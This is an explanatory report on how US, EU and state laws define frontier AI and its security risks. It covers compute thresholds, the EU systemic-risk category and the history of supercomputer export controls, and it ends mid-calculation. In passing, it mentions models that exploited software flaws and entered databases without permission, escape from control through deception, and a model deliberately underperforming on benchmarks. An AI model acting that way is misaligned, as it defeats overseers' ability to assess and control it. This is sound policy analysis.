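# How laws define frontier AI and its major security risks

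## What a legal definition of frontier AI has to do

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence models of their time. They are a subset of foundation models, which developers train on broad data and which they or others can adapt to many tasks. Since 2023 the US federal government, the European Union, South Korea and the states of California, New York and Illinois have adopted rules that single out frontier models or the companies that build them. Most of the rules concern extreme dangers, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, or a model escaping its developer's control. Some of these dangers were hypothetical when the first rules appeared, but by November 2026 models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and entered outside databases without permission, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues,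 2026), a study of how California might put its frontier AI law into effect.

The word "frontier" has no settled meaning, so a law that uses it has to choose one. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) lists definitions based on capability relative to other models, on capability combined with danger, and on the amount of computation used in training, along with the view that the term is mere hype. The Institute for Law and AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) points out that if a law leaves the term open, some companies will spend money complying with duties they do not have, others will break the law without meaning to, and the public will pay for the resulting litigation and be less well protected. Disagreement over the definition can also stop a law from passing. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of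 state bills with foreign approaches by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists definitions and scope among the details that have held up past legislation.

### Two definitions behind one duty

Suppose a legislature enacts this invented sentence:

> The developer of an advanced model shall report any grave incident to the Ministry within ten days.

Nobody can obey this reporting duty without two further definitions. Suppose "advanced model" means a model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and "grave incident" means an event in which a model contributes to the deaths of more than twenty people. The first is a scope definition, which determines which models or companies the law covers. The second is a risk definition, which determines which harms the duty concerns. If a small medical model recommends wrong doses and thirty patients die, its developer owes the Ministry no report,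 because the model is not "advanced". If a very large model exposes the private conversations of a million customers, its developer owes no report either, because nobody has died. The legislature could later change twenty deaths to five, or 10^26 to 10^25, and greatly expand the duty without changing the sentence that imposes it.

Legal duties depend on the two definitions to different degrees. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires every developer of a frontier model to publish a transparency report, a duty that depends almost entirely on the scope definition. The same developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) explains that one kind of critical safety incident is harm from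 a "catastrophic risk" that has materialized. A developer needs both definitions to identify that kind of incident.

Legislators have used several terms for severe danger from AI, and an event that counts under one may not count under the others. California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk". According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), this means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident, arising in one of a few listed ways, will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used "critical harm". The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models, and gives no casualty figure.

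"Major security risks" describes the same kinds of dangers in ordinary language, and none of these three texts uses it as a defined term. Some American proposals use similar wording. In the House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026) proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The findings of the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a Senate bill that never became law, refer to "extreme national security risks".

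### Who writes the definition

A legislature can write a definition into the statute itself (a statutory definition) or delegate that power to an agency, which then writes a regulatory definition. The Institute for Law and AI compares the two approaches. A statute is slow and politically difficult to pass, but for the same reasons it has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to overturn in court. An agency can employ specialists and can amend its definition without a new legislative majority. However, it generally cannot override the statute, and American courts have recently become stricter about how clearly a legislature must grant such power.

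Agencies are quicker than legislatures, but a US agency can still take from several months to several years to get from a proposed change in a regulation to a final rule. It must normally publish the proposal, take public comments, answer them, publish the final rule, and then wait another 30 to 60 days before the rule takes effect. For economically significant rules, review by a White House office typically adds several more months. An agency can skip steps for "good cause". The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, did so in October 2023 when it waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule that stopped sales of certain advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also shorten the procedure by statute or set the agency a deadline. A faster process gives outsiders less chance to point out mistakes, and a technical definition may contain many.

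Several compromises lie between the two pure forms. The EU legislature wrote a compute figure into the AI Act and let the European Commission amend it. The 2024 Senate bill would have kept the power in Congress but had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes at least every two years. California moved in the same direction while SB 53 was under debate. Legislators removed the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. They replaced it with an annual report in which the state's technology department advises the Legislature on scope, so only the Legislature can change the definition.

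### Precise rules and open standards

Lawmakers also have to choose how exact the wording should be. Lawyers call "no faster than 100 kilometres an hour" a rule, and a driver can check compliance on the speedometer. "No faster than is reasonable in the conditions" is a standard. It covers fog, ice and a school crossing without mentioning any of them, but a driver doesn't learn exactly what it required until a court decides the case.

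President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since rescinded, contained both kinds of definition. Its broad definition covered models with, among other features, ["high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security"](#).

Its second definition, a placeholder until the Commerce Department wrote something more detailed, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could apply this test with simple arithmetic, but to apply the first it had to guess what an official would consider a high level of performance and a serious risk.

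Precise wording can become outdated. A numerical threshold stays where the legislature set it while the technology changes, so companies can fully comply with a test that no longer identifies the models that caused concern. Open wording adapts because whoever applies it can consider new facts, but it also leaves officials and judges to decide which models the law covers, and the first company with a hard case learns the answer at its own expense. Many legislatures therefore combine a broad statutory phrase with a numerical threshold that an agency can revise.

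### What a scope definition can measure

Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the most common element. Its attraction is that a developer can estimate it on paper. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters. The usual estimate follows:

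training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 operations

That is almost four times the 10^25 at which EU law presumes that a model belongs in its most heavily regulated class, and a little over a third of the 10^26 threshold in the 2023 order and SB 53. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens. A developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can predict whether a law will cover the model in time to prepare. A regulator can check the figure afterwards.

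Legislators use training compute, measured in arithmetic operations, as a proxy for capability, because models trained with more compute tend to be able to do more. They in turn use capability as a proxy for risk. The Institute for Law and AI warns that definitions built on nested proxies can easily stop serving their purpose. As training methods improve, developers can build highly capable models below the compute threshold, which makes the definition underinclusive. The link between capability and risk is weak from the start, because a very capable model may be demonstrably low in risk, and a definition that covers such a model is overinclusive. Developers can also deliberately keep a model just under the threshold for no technical reason.

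A definition based on a compute threshold also has to specify which operations count. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses early compute thresholds as its example of a proxy going wrong. Those thresholds focused on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. Two other uses of compute have since grown in importance: reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks, and test-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. SB 53 includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in its total (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A training threshold still misses test-time compute, because that computation happens after training is over.

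Parameter counts and the size of the training data are as easy to check as training compute, but they track performance less closely. The type of data can also help identify risky models. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousand times lower than its general threshold, on the reasoning that a small model of that kind might be dangerous in one field.

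A legislature can avoid the first proxy by defining scope through measured capability. Evaluators test a model on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, and the law covers models above a certain score. An order that President Trump signed in June 2026 uses a classified benchmark in this way for cyber capabilities, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Such a test still works when training becomes more efficient. But evaluators can generally run it only once a model exists, so it is poorly suited to triggering duties that should apply during training, and good benchmarks for general-purpose models are hard to build. A broad benchmark can also miss a specialised model that scores poorly overall but is dangerous in one area. Brundage and colleagues raise the possibility that a model may deliberately perform below its ability.

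Defining scope by risk itself would remove both proxies and let a regulator exempt a capable model that had proved harmless, but risk is the hardest of all to measure. It depends on who has access to the model, what safeguards surround it and what an attacker could have done without it. Rigorous safety evaluation was still at an early stage when the Institute for Law and AI surveyed it. The 2023 order partly defined scope by risk. It named dangerous tasks, such as designing chemical weapons, and considered how well a model performed them, but it did not specify the size of the risk.

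Some of the worry about frontier models comes from their novelty, so a definition can cover models that regulators do not yet understand. A model would leave the frontier category once regulators knew it well. There is a precedent in American chemicals law. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, the Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the country, and any substance missing from the list is "new" and subject to extra control. Novelty is harder to judge for models. A chemical has a fixed identity that a manufacturer can look up, whereas a developer may change a model repeatedly after release, and no list can show whether anyone understands its abilities. An official would have to decide, or the law would have to use another proxy.

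Deployment is easier to count. The EU's criteria include the number of registered users, and a draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball sets a threshold of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over twelve months. User counts are most useful where harm grows with the number of people exposed, but thresholds based on them take effect late. If a product had 40 million monthly users from its first month, and the months before its launch counted as zero, its twelve-month average would not reach 25 million until the eighth month. A model that a company uses only internally would never reach the threshold, but it could still be stolen or escape control.

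The last common element is the size of the company, which regulators can read from its accounts. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, go further and argue that frontier statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models. A revenue threshold exempts small firms and is easy to administer. But revenue measures past sales, so a well-funded laboratory could train a very powerful model before it had earned much. A test based on research spending would cover that laboratory, though it might also cover a large company whose models are mediocre.

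A law can combine these elements, and its coverage then depends both on the numerical thresholds and on whether the law requires one condition or all of them. Under EU law, a model can qualify through its compute or through other evidence of its capabilities, so each route covers some models that the other misses. Most duties in SB 53 apply only when both the model and the company are large, which exempts firms that meet only one condition. A legislature will tend to accept any one condition if it worries more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless firm, and to require all of them if it worries more about the burden.

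### Why the law rarely uses the researchers' definition

Researchers usually define the frontier by comparison with other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as models and whole systems, including their tools and surrounding software, that perform "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of benchmarks. Under the Forum's test, if the best model that has been in wide use for a year scores 60 on a given scale, a new model that scores 65 is frontier. Once today's best model, which scores 80, has been in wide use for a year, a score of 65 no longer qualifies.

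This definition fits the ordinary sense of the word far better than 10^26 does, and legislatures don't have to keep revising a number. But it has serious drawbacks as a trigger for legal duties. A company's obligations would depend on its rivals' products, so the law could start or stop applying to it without any change on its part. Somebody would have to choose the benchmarks and rule on disputed scores. The number of models covered would also vary with the speed of progress, since hardly any would beat the year-old leader in a slow year and a great many would in a fast one. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the problem and observe that regulators tend to prefer compute, revenue and spending because imperfect proxies are easier to administer and more predictable for companies.

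A relative definition would stop covering an old model once better ones appear, even if the old model can still help a novice make a pathogen. That makes sense if the main concern is that new models are unfamiliar, but much less sense if the concern is the pathogen.

The EU has come closest to writing a relative test into statute. Its AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by reference to the most advanced models, and presumes that a model has them if its training compute exceeds a fixed figure (Center for Data Innovation, 2026). The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a "dynamic definition" based on the capabilities that matter for the relevant risks. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* (2026) also treats a technically correct definition as less pressing than a policy that captures the most worrying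 capabilities. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts thresholds as imperfect but necessary, and recommends that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as change the number. Replacing the metric is a larger power than adjusting a compute threshold, and a legislature that wants an agency to have it would be wise to grant it explicitly.

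## Supercomputer export controls and the 2023 executive order

American export controls on supercomputers have already gone through both kinds of revision. Officials raised the threshold for years, then replaced the metric. From the early 1990s until 2006, the Commerce Department decided which computers needed an export licence by their "composite theoretical performance", measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters calculated this figure from a machine's design, without testing it. A computer that could perform at most two billion operations a second rated about 2,000 MTOPS.

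The US government wanted to keep fast computers away from countries that might use them to simulate nuclear tests or design weapons, but it also wanted American firms to continue selling the same machines to weather forecasters and engineers. It used speed as a proxy for military usefulness, much as training compute is now a proxy for AI capability.

### A threshold that rose almost a thousandfold

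In 1992 any computer above 195 MTOPS needed a licence. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a Commerce Department rule, raised that level in February 1994, and the President raised it five more times between July 1999 and January 2002. The table draws on McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006), a study written for Congress, and *Export Controls* (2000), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. From 1996 on, its figures are for "tier 3", a group of about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel.

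| Date | Exports above this level needed a licence |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 2,000 for military buyers |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers, 6,500 for military buyers |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS for all buyers |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS |
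| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 "weighted teraflops", a new measure |

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions to the control threshold after 1993 and a nearly thousandfold increase over eight years, or about one doubling every ten months. By 2004, a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, thirty to sixty times the speed of a "supercomputer" in 1992. If Commerce had kept the original threshold, it would have had to license exports of home computers.

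The export threshold rose with the market, even though computers below it still had military uses. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, so from 1994 onwards the threshold was higher than the computing power used to design the country's most advanced warplane. GAO found 47 military applications that ran on machines between 20,000 and 28,000 MTOPS, the range that the August 2000 change released to civilian buyers in tier 3. The executive branch answered that such machines would soon be on sale everywhere and that nobody could control them.

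### A report and a waiting period

Congress did not approve the increases, but the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1998 entitled it to an explanation and some delay. The act required exporters to notify Commerce before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country, and if another department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence after all. To raise this notification level, the President had to send Congress a written justification and then wait six months, which Congress later cut to 60 days.

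The President could still raise the licensing level at once, so it could differ from the notification level. In August 2000 he set the licensing level at 28,000 MTOPS with immediate effect, while the notification level stayed at 12,500 until the following February. An exporter selling a 20,000 MTOPS machine to China that October did not automatically need a licence, but had to notify Commerce and might then need one after all. Chips were also getting faster during the delay. The fastest mass-market processor in August 2000 ran at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, and the industry expected one of 6,100 by the autumn.

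Each justification had to cover whether foreign suppliers already sold comparable machines, every potential military use at the new level, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed the reports and found each one inadequate. The August 2000 report covered 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. Officials had chosen 28,000 MTOPS mainly because manufacturers expected to sell a 26,000 MTOPS machine in early 2001.

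The January 2002 increase in the threshold, from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, was based on a forecast that proved wrong. In December 2001 the President told Congress that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors, running at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available in early 2002. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers he had named and found that by May 2002 only Unisys was making such a server, and some of the others had no plans to. An industry coalition had asked for the change by letter, and Commerce officials told GAO that they had done no formal study of foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Congress therefore received notice and paperwork, but no independent assessment of whether the new threshold was safe.

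### Why the measure itself failed

The controls applied to individual machines, but by the late 1990s a buyer could link many cheap ones into a cluster. Clusters of ordinary components had reached about 70,000 MTOPS when GAO reported in December 2000, two and a half times the limit the President had just set. Clemson University had such a cluster, as did a research centre in India, a tier 3 country. Analysts at the Lawrence Livermore nuclear laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

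Government agencies never fully agreed on how large this loophole was. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that a cluster was easier to build than to operate, because staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand without a vendor's software. In an October 2001 analysis, the Defense Department concluded that clusters could not match a single high-performance machine. The State Department disagreed the next year, arguing that clustering had made the controls unworkable.

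MTOPS was also inaccurate for single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock rate and left out how quickly the machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between processors. Experts whom the Defense Department convened in 1997 found that real performance could differ from the calculated figure by a factor of two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the rule that abandoned MTOPS, adds that the formula counted simple multimedia operations on cheap chips, which overstated their scientific power by up to a factor of two. The formula also arguably understated the power of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers and which mattered most for national security.

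The problems with MTOPS were known before 2006. A 1995 study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense departments called it a poor benchmark. Replacing it was hard because alternatives such as counting processors or measuring memory bandwidth raised new problems of definition or required more confidential data from manufacturers. Some experts wanted no metric at all, and a commission of the think tank CSIS concluded in 2001 that no single parameter could measure a system's performance. Others defended MTOPS as imperfect but better than having no common measure.

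The statute also slowed changes to the controls. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending them, but the 1998 act required them, and in May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's provisions. The need for international agreement caused further delay. The United States had moved to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002 without the consent of its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting countries that agree on common control lists. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records that the group revised its own list that December and that Commerce took another year to put the revision into American regulations.

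The replacement, adjusted peak performance, counts only 64-bit floating-point operations, the precise arithmetic that scientific work needs, and multiplies the peak rate by a weight for the type of machine:

adjusted peak performance = weight × peak rate in trillions of operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. A vector machine with a peak rate of one trillion operations per second scores 0.9 and exceeds the limit of 0.75. A machine built from ordinary processors with twice the peak rate scores 0.6 and falls below it. The new formula corrected for the old one's main bias, but it relied on two weights that the bureau described in part as rough approximations.

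GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reports that officials could not document how they had arrived at the threshold of 0.75. Under that threshold, 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed under extensive conditions since 2002 could go to countries such as China and Russia without a licence or conditions. The President reported another increase to Congress in June 2016, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation*.

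The 2006 rule illustrates the risk of writing a threshold into several parts of a law. A provision on processing times for licence applications contained its own figure of 500 MTOPS, which officials had overlooked every time they raised the main threshold.

### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, again used a computing threshold to trigger a security rule. The order required companies to report to the government if they were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* reproduces the order's two definitions of that term.

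The descriptive definition covered a model that its developer had trained on broad data, generally through self-supervision, in which the model learns by predicting parts of the data and needs no human labels. The model had to contain at least tens of billions of parameters and be useful in a wide range of contexts. It also had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks posing "a serious risk to security", to the national economy or to public health. The order gave three examples:

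- making it substantially easier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- escaping human control through deception.

A developer could not take its model out of the definition by adding safeguards. If the dangerous ability was there underneath, the model counted.

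Suppose a company had a model with 70 billion parameters that answered questions about laboratory chemistry. The company could read the parameter count from its own files, but it also had to decide whether the model "substantially" lowered the barrier for a novice, which depends on how much a novice can already learn from textbooks. Even if the model did badly, the company had to ask whether somebody could "easily" improve it, which depends on who that person is and how much they can spend. Two competent evaluators could reach different answers without either making a mistake.

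The numerical definition, with its thresholds of 10^26 operations and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, required none of this. (Deciding whether data are "primarily" biological might take some judgement in a mixed case, but few developers would be in doubt.)

The reporting duty depended on the numerical definition. A general-purpose model that had used 9 × 10^25 operations and was excellent at designing nerve agents would have fitted the description, but its developer would not have had to report it under the interim threshold. A model with unremarkable abilities that had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations would have triggered the duty. The order's drafters gained certainty but accepted the same kind of error that MTOPS had produced.

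The 10^26 threshold in the 2023 executive order was meant to be temporary. The order directed the Commerce Department to define the "technical conditions" for models and computing clusters that would trigger reporting, and to update them regularly. This gave Commerce wide authority: it could have raised or lowered the threshold, or replaced training compute with another measure. Replacing MTOPS, the measure used in supercomputer export controls, had taken more than a decade.

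The interim rules for clusters applied to those with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and networking faster than 100 gigabits per second (Ansari, 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At full theoretical capacity, a cluster of that speed would need a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training would take longer because it never runs at the theoretical peak. The government would therefore have learned about the machines that could cross that threshold as well as about the models.

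In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, which kept the threshold for models at 10^26 operations. Companies that passed this threshold, or planned to within six months, would have had to report every quarter on their training, their protections against model theft and their safety test results. Owners of very large clusters would also have had to report. President Trump ended the scheme when he revoked the order in January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

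Ansari credits the order with showing that compute-based reporting is administratively workable. The evidence for that is thin, since Commerce never completed the permanent rule, and Ansari acknowledges that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate if a developer wanted to mislead. The threshold outlived the order because state legislators, first in California, had adopted it. It was originally a stopgap that an agency was supposed to revise regularly, but under SB 53 it is a fixed number that only the Legislature can change.

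### Why 10^26

The order does not explain why it set the threshold at 10^26 operations. The Institute for Law and AI infers that the drafters wanted reports on the next generation of models but not the existing one. When it wrote in 2024, developers had trained the most capable models with 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above 10^26 would have used at least twice as much compute as any known model. A training run of that size also cost more than $100 million at the time, so the reporting duty did not reach universities and small companies.

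The 10^26 threshold therefore measures novelty. Nobody could have shown that models become dangerous at that point, because no such model was known to exist. The threshold would also become outdated quickly. According to Ansari, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, and 10^26 is only one doubling above 5 × 10^25. The drafters may have thought this acceptable because Commerce was to supply a better definition, but legislators who copied the number without delegating the definition to an agency had less reason to accept it.

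### What the MTOPS record predicts

The Institute for Law and AI cites MTOPS as a warning about technical definitions in law that are updated too slowly. Officials doubled the MTOPS thresholds about every ten months and still struggled to keep up. A threshold for AI training compute might have to rise even faster. If compute went on doubling every six months, a legislature that wanted to keep the threshold at twice the training compute of the largest known model would have to double the number twice a year, which is more often than legislatures amend statutes. After eight years the threshold would be about 65,000 times its starting level, compared with a thousandfold rise for MTOPS.

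This history suggests that an outdated metric will stay in use longer than an outdated threshold. Raising the MTOPS threshold took months, but replacing MTOPS took more than ten years after the first official study found it inadequate, partly because a statute referred to it by name and partly because each alternative had its own faults. When officials do revise a threshold, they may have little information beyond what companies tell them. The 190,000 MTOPS threshold came from an industry forecast, and compute rules in the United States and the EU likewise rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical means of checking them.

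The analogy between MTOPS and training compute does not hold for clustering, the problem that did most to discredit MTOPS. MTOPS measured how fast one machine could work, so a buyer could avoid the limit by linking several slower ones. Training compute measures the total work that went into a model, so a developer that spreads its training over ten thousand chips or three data centres still has to count every operation. The nearest equivalent to a cluster is a model that owes its abilities to computation outside the count. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. Whether this avoids the limit depends on how the law tells developers to count, so a legislature can narrow the gap by careful drafting, which Commerce could not have done with a rule about individual computers.

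The two kinds of rule also ask different things of companies. An export control blocks a sale or holds it up, and it accomplishes nothing if the customer can buy a similar machine elsewhere. That is why foreign availability dominated every decision about MTOPS and why manufacturers pressed so hard for increases. A duty to report keeps its value even if a dozen foreign laboratories have similar models, because the government still learns something about the domestic one, and a company that reports unnecessarily loses some staff time but no customer. So a training threshold can afford to be somewhat too low. This holds only while the duties stay light. If a law attached a licence or a ban on release to the same number, the pressure on it would look much more like the pressure on MTOPS. (The United States did apply export controls to AI models in 2026, though under older laws.)

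Finally, the MTOPS limit only ever needed to go up. Ordinary computers got faster every year, so the government stopped controlling the slowest machines it had controlled the year before. With a training threshold, the spread of large training runs is a reason to raise the number, but more efficient training is a reason to lower it. A regulator that can only change the number has to choose between covering models that have become ordinary and missing capable models trained with less compute.

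## The European Union's "systemic risk" category and South Korea's compute rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to belong in the Act's strictest class, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The company can argue that its model should stay out of the class. The European Commission, which is the regulator, can also add models below the threshold.

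The Act requires providers, its term for those who develop a model and place it on the EU market, to meet some transparency and copyright duties for every general-purpose model. If a model has systemic risk, they must also evaluate it, assess and reduce its risks, test it against deliberate attack, report serious incidents and protect it from theft, according to The Star's *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). Open-source developers are exempt from some of the general duties, but they lose that exemption if their model is classed as having systemic risk, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

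### The chain of definitions

*Article 3*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, contains the main definitions, which build on one another. A general-purpose AI model displays "significant generality", competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. The definition sets no numerical threshold. It excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

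"High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Researchers favour this kind of relative test, but the Act doesn't specify a scale or a margin. If today's best model scores 80 on some benchmark, a new model that scores 81 plainly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a score of 75 is close enough.

"Systemic risk" then depends on high-impact capabilities. A risk counts as systemic if it meets all of these conditions:

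- it is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models;
- it has a significant impact on the Union market, because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole;
- it can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies and products that build on the model.

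The Act sets no minimum amount of harm for a systemic risk, unlike the American statutes, which specify numbers of casualties and dollar amounts. The threshold for reporting incidents is much lower. A "serious incident" includes the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment. A provider may therefore have to report an event that is far too small to be a systemic risk.

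The conditions for classification in *Article 51*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, concern a model's capabilities and do not mention systemic risk. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that capabilities alone cannot determine classification, because a model with near-perfect safeguards would then count as systemically risky simply for being among the most capable. They read Article 51 together with the definition in Article 3, so that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. The rebuttal procedure gives this reading some support, though it puts the burden of proof on the provider.

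### A presumption with exits and entrances

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

*Article 52*, also in the European Commission's edition, says a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition, or of learning that it will. A provider can know this well before training ends because training takes considerable planning and developers allocate the compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

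When it notifies the Commission, a provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, it rejects them and the model stays in the systemic-risk category. The Commission's guidelines let a company contest the presumption on the basis of the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). A provider therefore has a fairly good case if its model is weaker than its training compute suggests, but a harder one if it relies on safeguards around a very capable model, even if Hacker and colleagues are right that such a model may present no systemic risk.

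The Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the technical criteria: the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute (or, as a substitute, the cost, time or energy of training), and the kinds of input and output, such as text. Mishcon de Reya lists the rest, which include benchmark results, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and its number of registered end-users. The Annex also presumes that a model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU has a high impact on the internal market, unless someone shows otherwise. This presumption settles only one criterion, and the Commission still decides whether to designate the model, whereas the compute presumption leads directly to classification.

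Four invented models show how the routes combine.

| Model | Training compute | Other facts | Position under the Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 × 10^25 | Equals the best models | The presumption applies and the provider has little to argue |
| B | 1.2 × 10^25 | Far behind the best models | The provider must notify, but has a good argument against classification |
| C | 8 × 10^24 | Equals the best models | No presumption, but the provider must notify because of the model's capabilities |
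| D | 6 × 10^24 | Ordinary ability, 12,000 business users in the EU | Outside the class unless the Commission designates it |

A pure compute threshold would miss Model C. The Act covers it in principle, but the rule is hard to apply because the provider has to recognise that its model matches the state of the art, and the Act names no benchmark for this. If the provider does not report the model, the Commission may designate it after learning of it. After a designation under Annex XIII, the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

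### The guidelines of July 2025

On 18 July 2025 the Commission published *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* points out. A court could adopt a different reading. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the Commission had changed its position on several points since its working paper earlier that year and that further revisions were likely.

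The guidelines add a compute threshold to the definition of a general-purpose model, which has none. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, as text or audio, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is indicative, and the statutory definition still governs. For example, a model that could only transcribe speech would lack "significant generality" however much compute its developer had used to train it.

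The EU has two compute thresholds, a hundredfold apart. The lower one marks the general-purpose class, and the higher one creates a presumption of high-impact capabilities. Technology's Legal Edge notes that a smaller or more efficient variant stays in the general-purpose class if the developer made it from a larger model that met the test. Otherwise a developer could avoid that class by training one large model and selling only its variants.

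The choice of which computation to count towards the total matters more as developers put more effort into the later stages of training. Under the preamble to the Act, the total includes computation from any activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by another model). The guidelines follow this approach and exclude computation used only to test the model.

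Including synthetic data narrows the gap that distillation opens. Imagine a developer that trains a model of 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, of which a larger model with 400 billion parameters wrote 2 trillion. By the usual estimate, training the small model takes:

6 × (2 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^24 operations

Writing the text takes about two operations per parameter for each token:

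2 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^12) = 1.6 × 10^24 operations

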